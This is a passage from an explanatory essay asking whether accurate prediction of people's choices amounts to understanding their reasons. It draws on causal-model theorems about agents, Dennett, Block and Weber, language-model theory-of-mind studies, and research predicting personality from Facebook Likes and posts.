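- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so an agent that manages without being told needs at least as much causal knowledge.

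*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions in which the first condition doesn't hold.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose the coffee machine is broken on a known share q of afternoons, and the barista has to predict whether the student will leave with a coffee. If she buys one on 80% of afternoons when the machine works, he should predict that she will when (1 − q) × 0.8 is more than 0.5, which means q is less than 0.375. An observer who saw the barista switch his prediction at q = 0.375 could work out the 80% without ever watching the student. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to recover the whole causal model.

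In a follow-up, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue many different goals in one environment. They assumed a finite environment that the agent can fully observe and whose rules don't change. The agent must be able to achieve any goal made up of as many as n successive sub-goals, with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then reveal the probability P that a particular action will lead from one situation to another, with an error of at most:

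√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and at most about 0.05 when n is 201. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have learned such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, which is closer to the situation of people dealing with others' beliefs and wants.

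The follow-up bears less on reasons than the original theorem does. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which of two simultaneous features causes the other. Someone might learn that the student is tired and gloomy on the same afternoons, and plan around both, without knowing whether the tiredness causes the gloom. If she started taking something that removed only the tiredness, they would need to know that.

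### What the theorem implies about reasons

The 2024 theorem implies that if reasons are among the causes of a choice, and a predictor stays accurate through every local change to those causes, then its predictions contain enough information to reconstruct how the reasons lead to the choice. So a predictor that has learned only which features go together can't stay accurate through all such changes.

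This is a demanding condition. No predictor of human choices has to cope with every possible change to everything that affects those choices. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to encode less causal knowledge, but still some. An online shop whose prices change slightly each week may never encounter a change that requires it to know why its customers buy.

The theorem also excludes changes that add new variables to the environment, so whether it covers cultured meat depends on how the predictor describes food. If the predictor records only "meat" or "no meat", cultured meat doesn't fit its categories and the theorem doesn't apply. If it records whether a dish tastes of meat and whether it involved slaughter, cultured meat is a new combination of familiar features. McFadden made BART predictable in a similar way, by describing it in terms of time and cost. *Out-of-Variable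 Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) shows that a predictor can sometimes handle variables absent from its training data, but only under particular assumptions about how they affect the outcome.

The theorem also doesn't require a predictor to describe causes in terms of beliefs and wants. Davidson thought the laws connecting reasons with actions might turn out to be neurological, chemical or physical. A predictor that tracked the relevant brain states could satisfy the theorem without containing anything we would recognise as the diner's concern for animals.

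Encoding a cause isn't the same as understanding it. When Richens and Everitt write that robust control requires "understanding", they mean only that the agent has learned a causal model. Their proof concerns the information in the agent's decisions, so an enormous table listing the right decision for every possible change would also qualify. The 2025 paper also disclaims any deeper conclusion about what its agents know.

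### Better correlates

Someone who thinks correlates are enough can reply that the canteen's predictor only needed more data. Suppose it also had records of who donates to an animal charity, and the donors included 40 of the 50 people concerned about animals and 5 of the 50 who dislike the taste. If it predicted that the donors among these 100 people would accept cultured meat and the others would refuse, it would be right about 85 of them, and its overall accuracy would rise to 98.5%.

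The problem is knowing in advance that donations matter. Before cultured meat arrived, none of the 100 ordered meat, whether or not they donated. A predictor trained on those orders would have no basis for treating the two groups differently. A person could see the relevance immediately, because someone who gives money to protect animals probably avoids meat for a reason that doesn't apply to cultured meat.

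The predictor could also learn this from other data. The canteen might already sell plant-based burgers that taste like meat, which appeal to the first 50 but not to the others, or another town might have had cultured meat for a year. With such records, the predictor could forecast correctly without an explicit account of reasons. So how well correlates predict a new choice depends on how closely that choice resembles something already in the data.

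Evidence from real datasets suggests that a predictor often doesn't need to separate causes from correlations to work well enough in new conditions. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt examined 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained one predictor on all the available features and another only on features that plausibly caused the outcome, then tested both in a different domain. The predictors with all the features were more accurate in every task, in both the old domain and the new one, and their accuracy didn't fall more sharply when the domain changed. Nastl and Hardt also tested recent machine-learning methods designed to exploit causal structure, which did no better than standard predictors using the causal features.

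By contrast, *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes a hypothetical case of predicting lung cancer risk, in which a non-causal model makes smaller errors than a causal one on familiar data but larger errors after the relationships between the features change. The case shows that the danger is possible, but Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that it is less common in practice than the argument from causes might lead us to expect. Their outcomes weren't all choices, however, and their causal features weren't necessarily anyone's reasons. Discarding non-causal features can also remove useful clues to unmeasured causes. The results are therefore a good argument for keeping records of donations, but they don't show that a predictor can do without knowing what the donations indicate.

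One way to test whether the predictor that uses donations models the diners' reason, or just has a better proxy for it, is to break the link between donations and that reason. Suppose the canteen's owner starts making a small donation to the charity in every customer's name. A predictor that relies on the donation records would now predict that all 100 will accept cultured meat, and would again be wrong about half of them. A predictor that represented donations as an effect of concern for animals, and had information about the owner's scheme, would use only the earlier donations.

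One of Richens and Everitt's examples includes a proxy of this kind, a variable that has no effect on the outcome but shares information with one that does. An agent can use the proxy, but to remain accurate through every change it must also encode how the proxy depends on the real cause. By that standard, the simple donation predictor has only a better proxy. A more sophisticated predictor might combine donations with purchases of leather and free-range eggs, and stop relying on any sign that no longer reflected concern for animals. It would be much harder to say what this predictor lacked, because it would have something that functions as a representation of that concern, even if nobody had built one into it.

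## The view that predicting well is itself a way of understanding

Some philosophers would say that the canteen's most sophisticated predictor, which tracked the diners' concern for animals as the signs of it changed, lacked nothing important. Daniel Dennett gives the best-known argument for this in *True Believers* (1981). He held that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can reliably predict by attributing those beliefs and desires. If he was right, a predictor that relies on the pattern these beliefs and desires form has found the person's reasons, because those reasons are nothing more than that pattern.

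### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to notice, and what it ought to want, starting with basics such as food, comfort and survival. We then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

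A false belief needs a special history to explain it. Othello holds his because he trusts Iago, who has lied to him, and a forecaster who knows this can attribute the belief to Othello and use it to predict his choices.

On Dennett's account, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by attributing beliefs and desires to it is a believer, and a thermostat differs from a person only in degree. He had to explain why this doesn't make everything a believer, since we could perfectly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it thinks it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. He excluded the lectern because the supposition gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. Some explanations of human behaviour have the same fault. If an employee never opened the letter about her pension, saying that she "wanted the default"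 adds nothing to the prediction that she will do nothing.

Dennett thought that the stance works with people almost all the time, but he had coarser predictions in mind than whether someone will exercise, which intentions predict poorly. He accepted that the stance can't forecast a trader's exact purchases. As an example of what it can predict, he imagined an American secretary of state who suddenly announces that he is a paid Soviet agent. Nobody has a base rate for such an event, yet we can confidently predict that the president will consult the cabinet and remove him from his duties, and that newspapers will write about it. The stance seems most valuable in cases like this, where no record of similar choices exists.

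### What the Martians miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested an objection. Suppose Martians understood physics so well that they could predict everything we do by calculating the movements of our particles, without attributing a belief to anyone. Our beliefs might then seem to exist only for observers too limited to do the physics.

Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the same order through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see that all these movements would count as the same order, they have missed a pattern that supports further predictions.

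He also imagined a contest in which a Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and predict what will happen next. She repeats that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a vast number of interactions, including how the driver will brake at a junction to avoid a collision. Because it lacks the concepts of belief and desire, the Martian would find the human's success almost magical.

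The example shows that perfect prediction can lack understanding. It also suggests that the human, who needed only one side of a telephone call, grasped something the Martian didn't. This second conclusion goes beyond Dennett's theory, which is more about having beliefs than about understanding someone who has them. The conclusion is reasonable if the predictor actually uses the pattern. But the Martian and the human made the same forecast, so an accuracy score couldn't show which of them had used it.

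Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a more exact account of what makes a pattern real. Suppose a picture has 900 dots, in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with a few errors. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of the exceptions takes fewer. Ten bits can identify any dot, so a list of nine exceptions takes 90 bits, and the rule adds a few more. As errors increase, the saving shrinks and eventually disappears. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description.

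Beliefs and desires can similarly shorten a description of what a person does. "She wants to finish her essay and thinks caffeine will help" covers the student buying coffee at four, buying tea when the coffee machine is broken, walking to another café when the first is shut, and buying nothing the day after the deadline. The description has exceptions, but we accept them because it is simple.

This tolerance for error allows two conflicting interpretations of a person to predict equally well. Dennett imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her well overall, but they disagree about some cases, including whether she will take her own life. Each treats the misses as noise, and neither does better in the long run. Dennett concluded that there need be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Anyone who thinks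 that Ella has one definite reason for each thing she does will find this hard to accept. It also limits what successful prediction could show about her reasons, because a rival account of them might predict her equally well.

### A machine with every answer

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that behaviour alone can't show that a system is intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies convincing, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After each new sentence from the person, it repeats the search with everything typed so far.

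The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. If the programmers knew Aunt Bertha well enough, the machine would also predict her answers very well, but the programmers would be the ones who understood her.

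One objection to Block's argument is that nobody could build the machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and a conversation contains 100 of them, the list needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That reply works against a definition, but it matters less when judging an actual predictor, because a program that answers well across a huge range of questions can't be storing every answer and must be using a more compact method.

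Some AI researchers wanted to rule out Block's machine by requiring intelligent systems to avoid this explosion in the number of cases. Block pointed out that anyone who adds this requirement accepts his main point, because it concerns how a system produces its answers as well as what they are. He also described a computer that would imitate a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in their body. It would need no enormous list, but he still denied that it was intelligent. This computer works much as Dennett's Martians do, so Block and Dennett agree to some extent that it matters how a prediction is made.

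### Seeing the point of an action

Thinkers in a much older tradition doubted that prediction is the right measure. In 1894 the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey contrasted explaining nature with understanding mental life, which he thought we can do partly by reliving another person's experience. The sociologist Max Weber developed the idea in *Economy and Society* (1922), using the example of a man chopping wood. We can see what the man is doing, but we understand why only when we know whether he is earning a wage, stocking up for his own fire or working off his anger.

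Weber thought that a statistical regularity, however uniform, remains incomprehensible if we can't see what the behaviour means to the people involved. But he also thought that a plausible interpretation is only a hypothesis until someone checks it against what people actually do. In his view, then, prediction can help test understanding, but the two are not the same.

Charles Taylor went further in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), arguing that practices such as voting and negotiating exist only because the participants share some idea of what they are doing, so an observer can't identify them from bodily movements alone. Dennett's share order is similar. But Taylor also argued that people change as they come to understand themselves in new terms, and that nobody can forecast such a change before the new concepts exist. So a historian may understand a religious revival that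 nobody at the time could have predicted.

Suppose a forecaster knows that her colleague wants to fast for Ramadan and that he believes it begins tomorrow. She can predict when he will eat, what he will refuse and how he will rearrange his meetings, but she may still not see why anyone would want to fast. Philosophers in Taylor's tradition would say that she doesn't fully understand what he is doing. A defender of Dennett could answer that she needs to know more of her colleague's beliefs and desires, such as what he thinks he owes to God, and that knowing them would improve her predictions too. That is probably true up to a point, but finding the fast worthwhile, or seeing how someone could, may not always improve a forecast.

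The philosopher Robert Gordon's account of how we understand others is closer to Dilthey's. Many psychologists had assumed that we predict people with an implicit theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. In the late 1980s, Gordon and others proposed that we instead use ourselves as a stand-in for the other person. According to Gordon's *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, we start by assuming that the other person sees and wants what we do, and correct this assumption when it leads to a wrong prediction.

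We expect a stranger to walk around a puddle. Gordon doubts that we learned this by watching people near puddles, and thinks we expect it because we wouldn't want wet feet ourselves. We have no general rule for whether a sprinter will go around a puddle on a running track, so we imagine wanting both to win and to stay dry, and our answer depends on whether it is a practice run. He compares the method to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last and records only the differences.

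Simulation would explain how the student's flatmate can understand the student without a theory of her. It also predicts that the flatmate will go wrong wherever she hasn't noticed a difference between the student and herself. For example, a flatmate who has never liked coffee may keep looking for a special reason why the student drinks it.

### Three tests

These arguments suggest three things to check, beyond accuracy, before saying that a predictor grasps someone's reasons.

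One test of understanding is whether a predictor covers many cases with few states. Block's machine fails because it needs a separate entry for every conversation, and the Martians fail because they calculate each way of ordering shares separately. But the barista's rule, "coffee at four", is short enough to pass, so passing the test isn't enough for understanding.

**Does it answer "what if" questions correctly?** The barista's rule can't predict what the student will do if the machine breaks or she finishes her essay. The arrival of cultured meat at the canteen was a test of this kind. The Martians pass easily because they can calculate what would happen in any situation, so this test should be used together with the first.

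**Do the program's explanations match what drives its predictions?** A program could predict the student's coffee from the time of day and then print "she is tired" because people usually find that convincing. We could test the explanation by telling the program that she has just slept for ten hours. If its prediction depends on her tiredness, the prediction should change.

All three are matters of degree, and people don't always pass the last one. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choice of stockings without mentioning position, though it had affected what they chose. We don't expect perfect self-knowledge from a flatmate, so it would be unfair to demand it of a program.

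### Evidence from language models

Language models are useful for trying out these tests, because researchers can ask them about a character's beliefs and actions separately, and can also alter their internal workings. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, used language models to generate 3,600 two-sentence stories, and kept only the 1,147 that all three human checkers approved. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would be right half the time. An updated version of the study gives these percentages of correct answers:

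| Model | What the character knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

The models nearly always answered correctly that Mary didn't know about the mould, but often predicted that she would act as if she did. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o, asked to think step by step, predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, reasoning as though he might know about the snake.

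The last column is harder to interpret because a choice can be reasonable in two senses. Paying for mouldy chips is reasonable given what Mary believes, but the mould is a normative reason against buying them. A model's answer that her choice is unreasonable may therefore reflect the mould rather than a mistake about her beliefs. The question about what she will do doesn't have this ambiguity.

When Gu and colleagues put each model's own answer about Mary's knowledge back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. So these models could usually work out the action from the belief when reminded of it. Without the reminder, they often didn't use the mental state they could name to make the prediction, which is the failure the third test is meant to detect.

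*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same gap in three smaller models. The gap was widest in Llama-3.1-8B, which identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted her behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Reminders helped much less with stories in which mental states change over time. Even when given a correct table of everyone's mental states, the three models answered only 14.5% to 42.2% of the questions about these stories correctly. Each question had seven or eight options. On these stories, the models seem to have lacked some of the ability to reason from mental states, as well as the habit of using them.

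*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports a similar gap in conversation, where models represented what a speaker intended more reliably than they acted on it. None of the models in the table is among the strongest of late 2026, and Saxena and colleagues left open whether the gap persists in larger models. But GPT-5's result shows that a newer model can give near-perfect answers about beliefs and still use them poorly.

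Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, came closest to running all three tests on one model. They described a man, Jason, standing next to a box, with a basket about fifty steps away. Each container held apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied the contents, what Jason believed the contents were and which fruit he liked, and asked GPT-4o which container he would open. A rule that combines beliefs, wants and effort fitted its answers better than any simpler rule they tried.

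They then moved the problem to a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and genres replace fruit. Every fruit case had an exact counterpart. If GPT-4o had used one compact account of how people choose, its answers should have matched closely across the two settings, but they correlated at only 0.48. When it inferred beliefs and wants from an action, its answers correlated across the settings at 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for wants.

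Some of this mismatch may be sensible, because waiting an hour and a half is a different burden from walking fifty steps. Muchovej and colleagues also deliberately avoided using human answers as the standard, so it is unclear how consistent people would be. Another of their tests avoids the first problem by staying within one setting. They gave GPT-4o an action, asked what belief or desire explained it, and checked whether the model's own predictions would lead from that explanation back to the action. Often they didn't, which means GPT-4o wasn't explaining behaviour in the same way it predicted it.

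Studies of the models' internal workings suggest that they do more than match stories to similar ones in their training data, which could otherwise explain failures like these. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used stories in which two characters each change an object, sometimes without the other seeing. They identified a mechanism that links each character to an object and its state, and retrieves that state when the model is asked what the character believes. If one character can see the other, a further step updates the observer's beliefs. A model with such a mechanism doesn't need to have stored the answer to each story.

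But the mechanism may not be specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) mainly studied the model Qwen2.5-14B. They found one group of components that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another that retrieves the answer. A photograph of a room can be out of date in the same way as a belief about it. This generality isn't a defect by the first test, since one state then covers even more cases. But people, unlike photographs, also have desires. To predict that Mary will pay for the chips, a model must combine her outdated belief about the can with her wish for something to eat.

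It is harder to establish whether a model's reasoning controls what it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced a model's internal state during a short stretch of reasoning with the state from another case. The model switched to the other case's action in 20.8% of pairs. The figure should have been close to 100% if the reasoning fully determined the action and the researchers had replaced everything that carried the reasoning. But they changed only some parts of the model and knew of no intervention that reliably steers it, so the reasoning may have had more influence than they could detect.

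## What computer judgments of personality from digital footprints show

The experiments on language models asked about invented characters, whereas researchers who study digital footprints, the records people leave by using digital services, make predictions about real people. Their results led to the popular claim that a computer can know someone better than her friends do. Most of their studies predict the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists usually measure these traits with a questionnaire in which people rate how well statements describe them.

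### Predicting traits from Likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had installed a Facebook app called myPersonality and shared their profiles and Likes. Many had also taken psychological tests. A Like is a click showing approval of a page about, for example, a band, a brand or a joke. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered 1 where the person had clicked and 0 where they hadn't. The average person had 170 Likes, so nearly all the entries were 0.

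The researchers then applied singular-value decomposition, a method that finds columns that tend to go together, and replaced the 55,814 columns with 100 numbers per person, called components. A regression gave each component a weight for each attribute they wanted to predict. For age, the equation had this form:

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the person's components and the βs are the weights. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation to avoid testing the equation on people they had fitted it to. They divided the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the equation to nine, used it to make predictions for the tenth, and repeated this until they had predictions for every group. Nothing in the equation stands for a belief, an aim or a value, so it is a correlate-based predictor.

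The predictions correlated at 0.75 with people's actual ages, 0.43 with their scores for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.39 for intelligence. The correlations for the other three personality traits and satisfaction with life ranged from 0.17 to 0.30, with satisfaction with life the lowest.

Kosinski and colleagues pointed out that people who took the openness test twice had scores that correlated at only 0.50, and concluded that Likes were roughly as informative about openness as the test itself. But 0.50 is a low benchmark, since even a ten-item questionnaire can be expected to have retest correlations of 0.79 to 0.90, according to *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits* (Marengo and Settanni, 2024). Likes may have come close to the test on openness partly because the test was unreliable.

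For attributes with two possible values, the researchers reported how often the model would correctly sort two people, one from each group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The figure was 95% for African American and white users, 93% for men and women, 88% for gay and straight men, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. It was only 60% for whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user was 21.

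These percentages are not the share of people whom the model classified correctly. Only 4.3% of the men counted as gay, according to their Facebook profiles. With a figure of 88%, a forecaster could choose a cut-off that labels roughly 80% of gay men and 20% of straight men as gay. Among 1,000 men, that would be 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men, so about 85% of the men labelled gay would be straight.

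Some of the most useful Likes had no evident link to the attribute they predicted. The best predictors of high intelligence included thunderstorms, science, the satirical television programme *The Colbert Report* and curly fries, though Kosinski and colleagues saw no obvious connection between intelligence and curly fries. A page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" was a strong predictor that a man was straight. Only 1,350 volunteers had taken the intelligence test and there were tens of thousands of pages, so a few pages may have made the list by chance. The overall correlation of 0.39 is more reliable, because the researchers measured it on people they hadn't used to fit the equation.

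The model added up many weak clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied on more popular and less informative Likes, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. A single random Like gave some predictive accuracy, and each additional Like improved it by less than the one before.

A model can make successful predictions from Likes of the curly fries page without explaining why those Likes are a useful clue. Perhaps the page happened to spread among university students, but the model would work equally well if the true explanation were something else. As with the student's reusable cup, the clue could also stop being useful, for instance if a restaurant chain gave a free portion to everyone who clicked Like.

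### Computers against friends

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), compared personality predictions from Likes with the opinions of people who knew the person. Their 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item questionnaire about their own personality. For those who had shared their Likes, the researchers predicted each trait with LASSO regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and so gives many of the less useful Likes a weight of zero. They again used ten-fold cross-validation, so each prediction came from an equation fitted to other people.

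The human judges were Facebook friends and relatives, who rated the person on a ten-item version of the questionnaire. *Facebook's Infection*, a University of Cambridge press release about the study, reports that one person judged each of 17,622 participants and two people judged each of another 14,410. The average correlation with the participants' own scores was 0.56 for the computer and 0.49 for the human judges.

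The computer's accuracy depended on how many Likes it had. It needed about 10 to outperform a colleague, 70 to outperform a friend or flatmate, 150 a parent or sibling, and 300 a spouse. The average Facebook user had about 227 at the time, enough for the computer to outperform a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

Youyou and colleagues also found that the computer's trait scores predicted life outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the human judges' ratings did. For some outcomes, the computer's scores were also better predictors than the participants' own trait scores.

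This is good evidence that the computer's scores contain useful information, because the model learned to predict questionnaire scores, not outcomes like substance use. But the information need not be about personality. Someone who likes Barack Obama's page is more likely to be a Democrat. If openness is also more common among Democrats, a model fitted to predict openness will probably give that page some weight. Its openness score will then partly reflect political views, and may predict them well even if it is a poor measure of openness.

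The computer also outperformed the participants only in a limited sense. Their Likes predicted some outcomes better than their answers to a personality questionnaire did, but a participant can tell a researcher whether she smokes without inferring it from her extraversion score.

### Does the computer know you better?

The study supports a much narrower claim than the University of Cambridge press release, which described this kind of AI as having the potential to "know us better than our closest companions".

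The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the person's own questionnaire. Suppose a man describes himself as calm and easy-going, while his wife of twenty years rates him as anxious and short-tempered. On this measure the wife is wrong, even if everyone else who knows him would agree with her. The model was trained on the self-descriptions of tens of thousands of people, while the friends had no such training in how people describe themselves. If fans of a certain band tend to overrate their own calmness, the model will predict the overrated scores, and the researchers will count those predictions as accurate.

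Youyou later co-authored *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* (Bailey, Matz and colleagues, 2020), which measured the distance between the self-rated traits of 10,560 myPersonality app users and the traits a computer predicted from their Likes or status updates. Bailey and colleagues took a large distance as a sign that the user was presenting an idealised self on Facebook, whereas the 2015 study had counted it as the computer's error.

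Users with smaller distances were slightly more satisfied with their lives, but this accounted for only about 1% of the variation in satisfaction. Adjusting for people's traits more than halved the link. Much of the distance is probably ordinary prediction error, and the data can't show how much of the rest, if any, comes from inauthentic posting. In a separate experiment, 90 students posted authentically for one week and in an idealised way for another, and reported better moods after the authentic week. That is some evidence that authentic posting affects mood, but it doesn't show that the distance measures authenticity.

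The computer's correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in people's scores (0.56² ≈ 0.31), and the friends' correlation of 0.49 accounts for about 24%. If scores and predictions follow bell curves, the computer would correctly identify which of two participants chosen at random has the higher score for a trait about 69% of the time, and a friend would do so about 66% of the time. That is a real difference in such a large sample, but both would be wrong about roughly a third of pairs.

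The friends could also report very little of what they knew. A ten-item form has two questions per trait and no room to add that someone is talkative at work but silent at family dinners. Random error in such a short form also tends to lower its correlation with other measures. The researchers found that their human judges were about as accurate as those in decades of earlier studies, so these friends weren't unusually poor judges. But the study doesn't show how well friends would do if they could use more of their knowledge.

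Even a perfect trait score would leave open most questions about what a person will choose and why. Suppose a model correctly places the coffee-drinking student high in conscientiousness. She might buy coffee at four o'clock because she is determined to finish an essay, or refuse it because she is careful about her sleep. A trait can hint at what she cares about, but it mainly describes how she compares with other people across many situations. Her flatmate, who knows about the essay, knows why she wants coffee today. A Big Five questionnaire doesn't cover that, so knowing it wouldn't count towards the flatmate's accuracy in a study like this one.

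### Smaller correlations in later studies

The 2015 figure of 0.56 is high for research of this kind. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports that a 2018 meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, and that a 2020 meta-analysis by Marengo and Montag found similar results. Marengo and Montag's paper, *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, says researchers usually collect people's questionnaire scores and then look for features of their Facebook data that predict those scores. Most of the field therefore relies on people's descriptions of themselves, as the 2015 study did.

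Smartphone data give comparable results. *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, 2023) pooled studies of phone activity and found small-to-moderate associations with the five traits. Records of calls and texts were especially useful for predicting extraversion, presumably because sociable people contact others more often.

A predictor with a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 would have done worse than the friends in the 2015 study. This comparison is rough because the studies differ in their participants, questionnaires and data. Youyou and colleagues had an unusually large sample and a long questionnaire, both of which would tend to raise the computer's correlation. Still, the comparison suggests that computer judgments were "more accurate than your friends" under one favourable set of conditions, not in general.

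If traits are stable, a person's old Likes should still be related to their personality today. Marengo and Settanni tested this with 601 Italian Facebook users who had at least ten years of Likes. They sorted the pages into 20 topics, such as nightclubs or theatre and the arts, counted each person's Likes on each topic in each year, and compared the counts with a personality questionnaire taken at the end.

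The correlations between personality traits and the topics of the pages people liked were small. People who scored higher for extraversion tended to like more pages about nightclubs (0.12) and restaurants (0.10), and people who scored higher for openness tended to like more pages about the arts (0.11). The strongest correlation was for conscientiousness, with higher scorers tending to like fewer pages about musicians and other artists (−0.15). Agreeableness and emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism, had no average correlation as large as 0.10 with any topic.

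In Marengo and Settanni's data, conscientiousness correlated negatively with every topic, including non-profit and political organisations, and with the total number of Likes (−0.15). They suggested that conscientious people are less interested in entertainment because they put a higher priority on being productive, but the negative correlations across all topics suggest that conscientious people may simply click Like less often. A forecaster could use these correlations without knowing which explanation is right, but someone trying to work out what these people enjoy could easily be misled.

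Most of the correlations changed little over the ten years, although openness was more closely linked to recent Likes than to old ones. However, the comparison could have missed real changes. With 601 people and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, two years' correlations would have to differ by nearly 0.2 to count as significantly different, at least by the standard formula for separate samples. A correlation of 0.12 could disappear without the change counting as significant. Unlike in the study by Kosinski and colleagues, conscientiousness had the most consistent links with Likes. Marengo and Settanni thought that differences in the methods or the participants might explain this. Such differences are a reason for caution when using a model fitted to one group of people to judge another.

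### Inferring traits from text

Before language models, predictors needed thousands of people's questionnaire scores to learn which Likes or words went with which traits. A language model can rate someone's extraversion from their posts without any scored examples, using whatever it has learned from other text about how outgoing people write.

Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts from each of 1,214 Italian users. The prompt described the five traits and asked for a rating from 1 to 7 on each. The researchers repeated every request ten times and compared the average ratings with the users' own answers to a ten-item questionnaire.

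*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) used conversations instead of existing posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short chats with each of 33 people, asking, for example, how they had handled a recent mistake. A language model then scored their traits from the transcripts, and the participants filled in a 50-item questionnaire. The table shows the correlations with self-reported traits from these two studies and the average correlations from the 2018 meta-analysis.

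| Trait | Digital footprints, 2018 meta-analysis | Facebook posts, Marengo and colleagues | Guided chats, Matšenas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Agreeableness | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

The chats look best, and follow-up questions plausibly help. But with only 33 people, the correlation of 0.58 for extraversion is compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 0.8, and the 0.38 for agreeableness with values from just above zero to about 0.6.

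Participants rated the chat-based and questionnaire-based results equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5 on average. The ratings matched even for agreeableness, where the two methods' scores differed significantly, so a person's feeling that a profile is right seems to be a weak check on it. Matšenas and colleagues also acknowledged that validating one measure of personality against a self-report is circular, because nobody can observe "true personality" directly.

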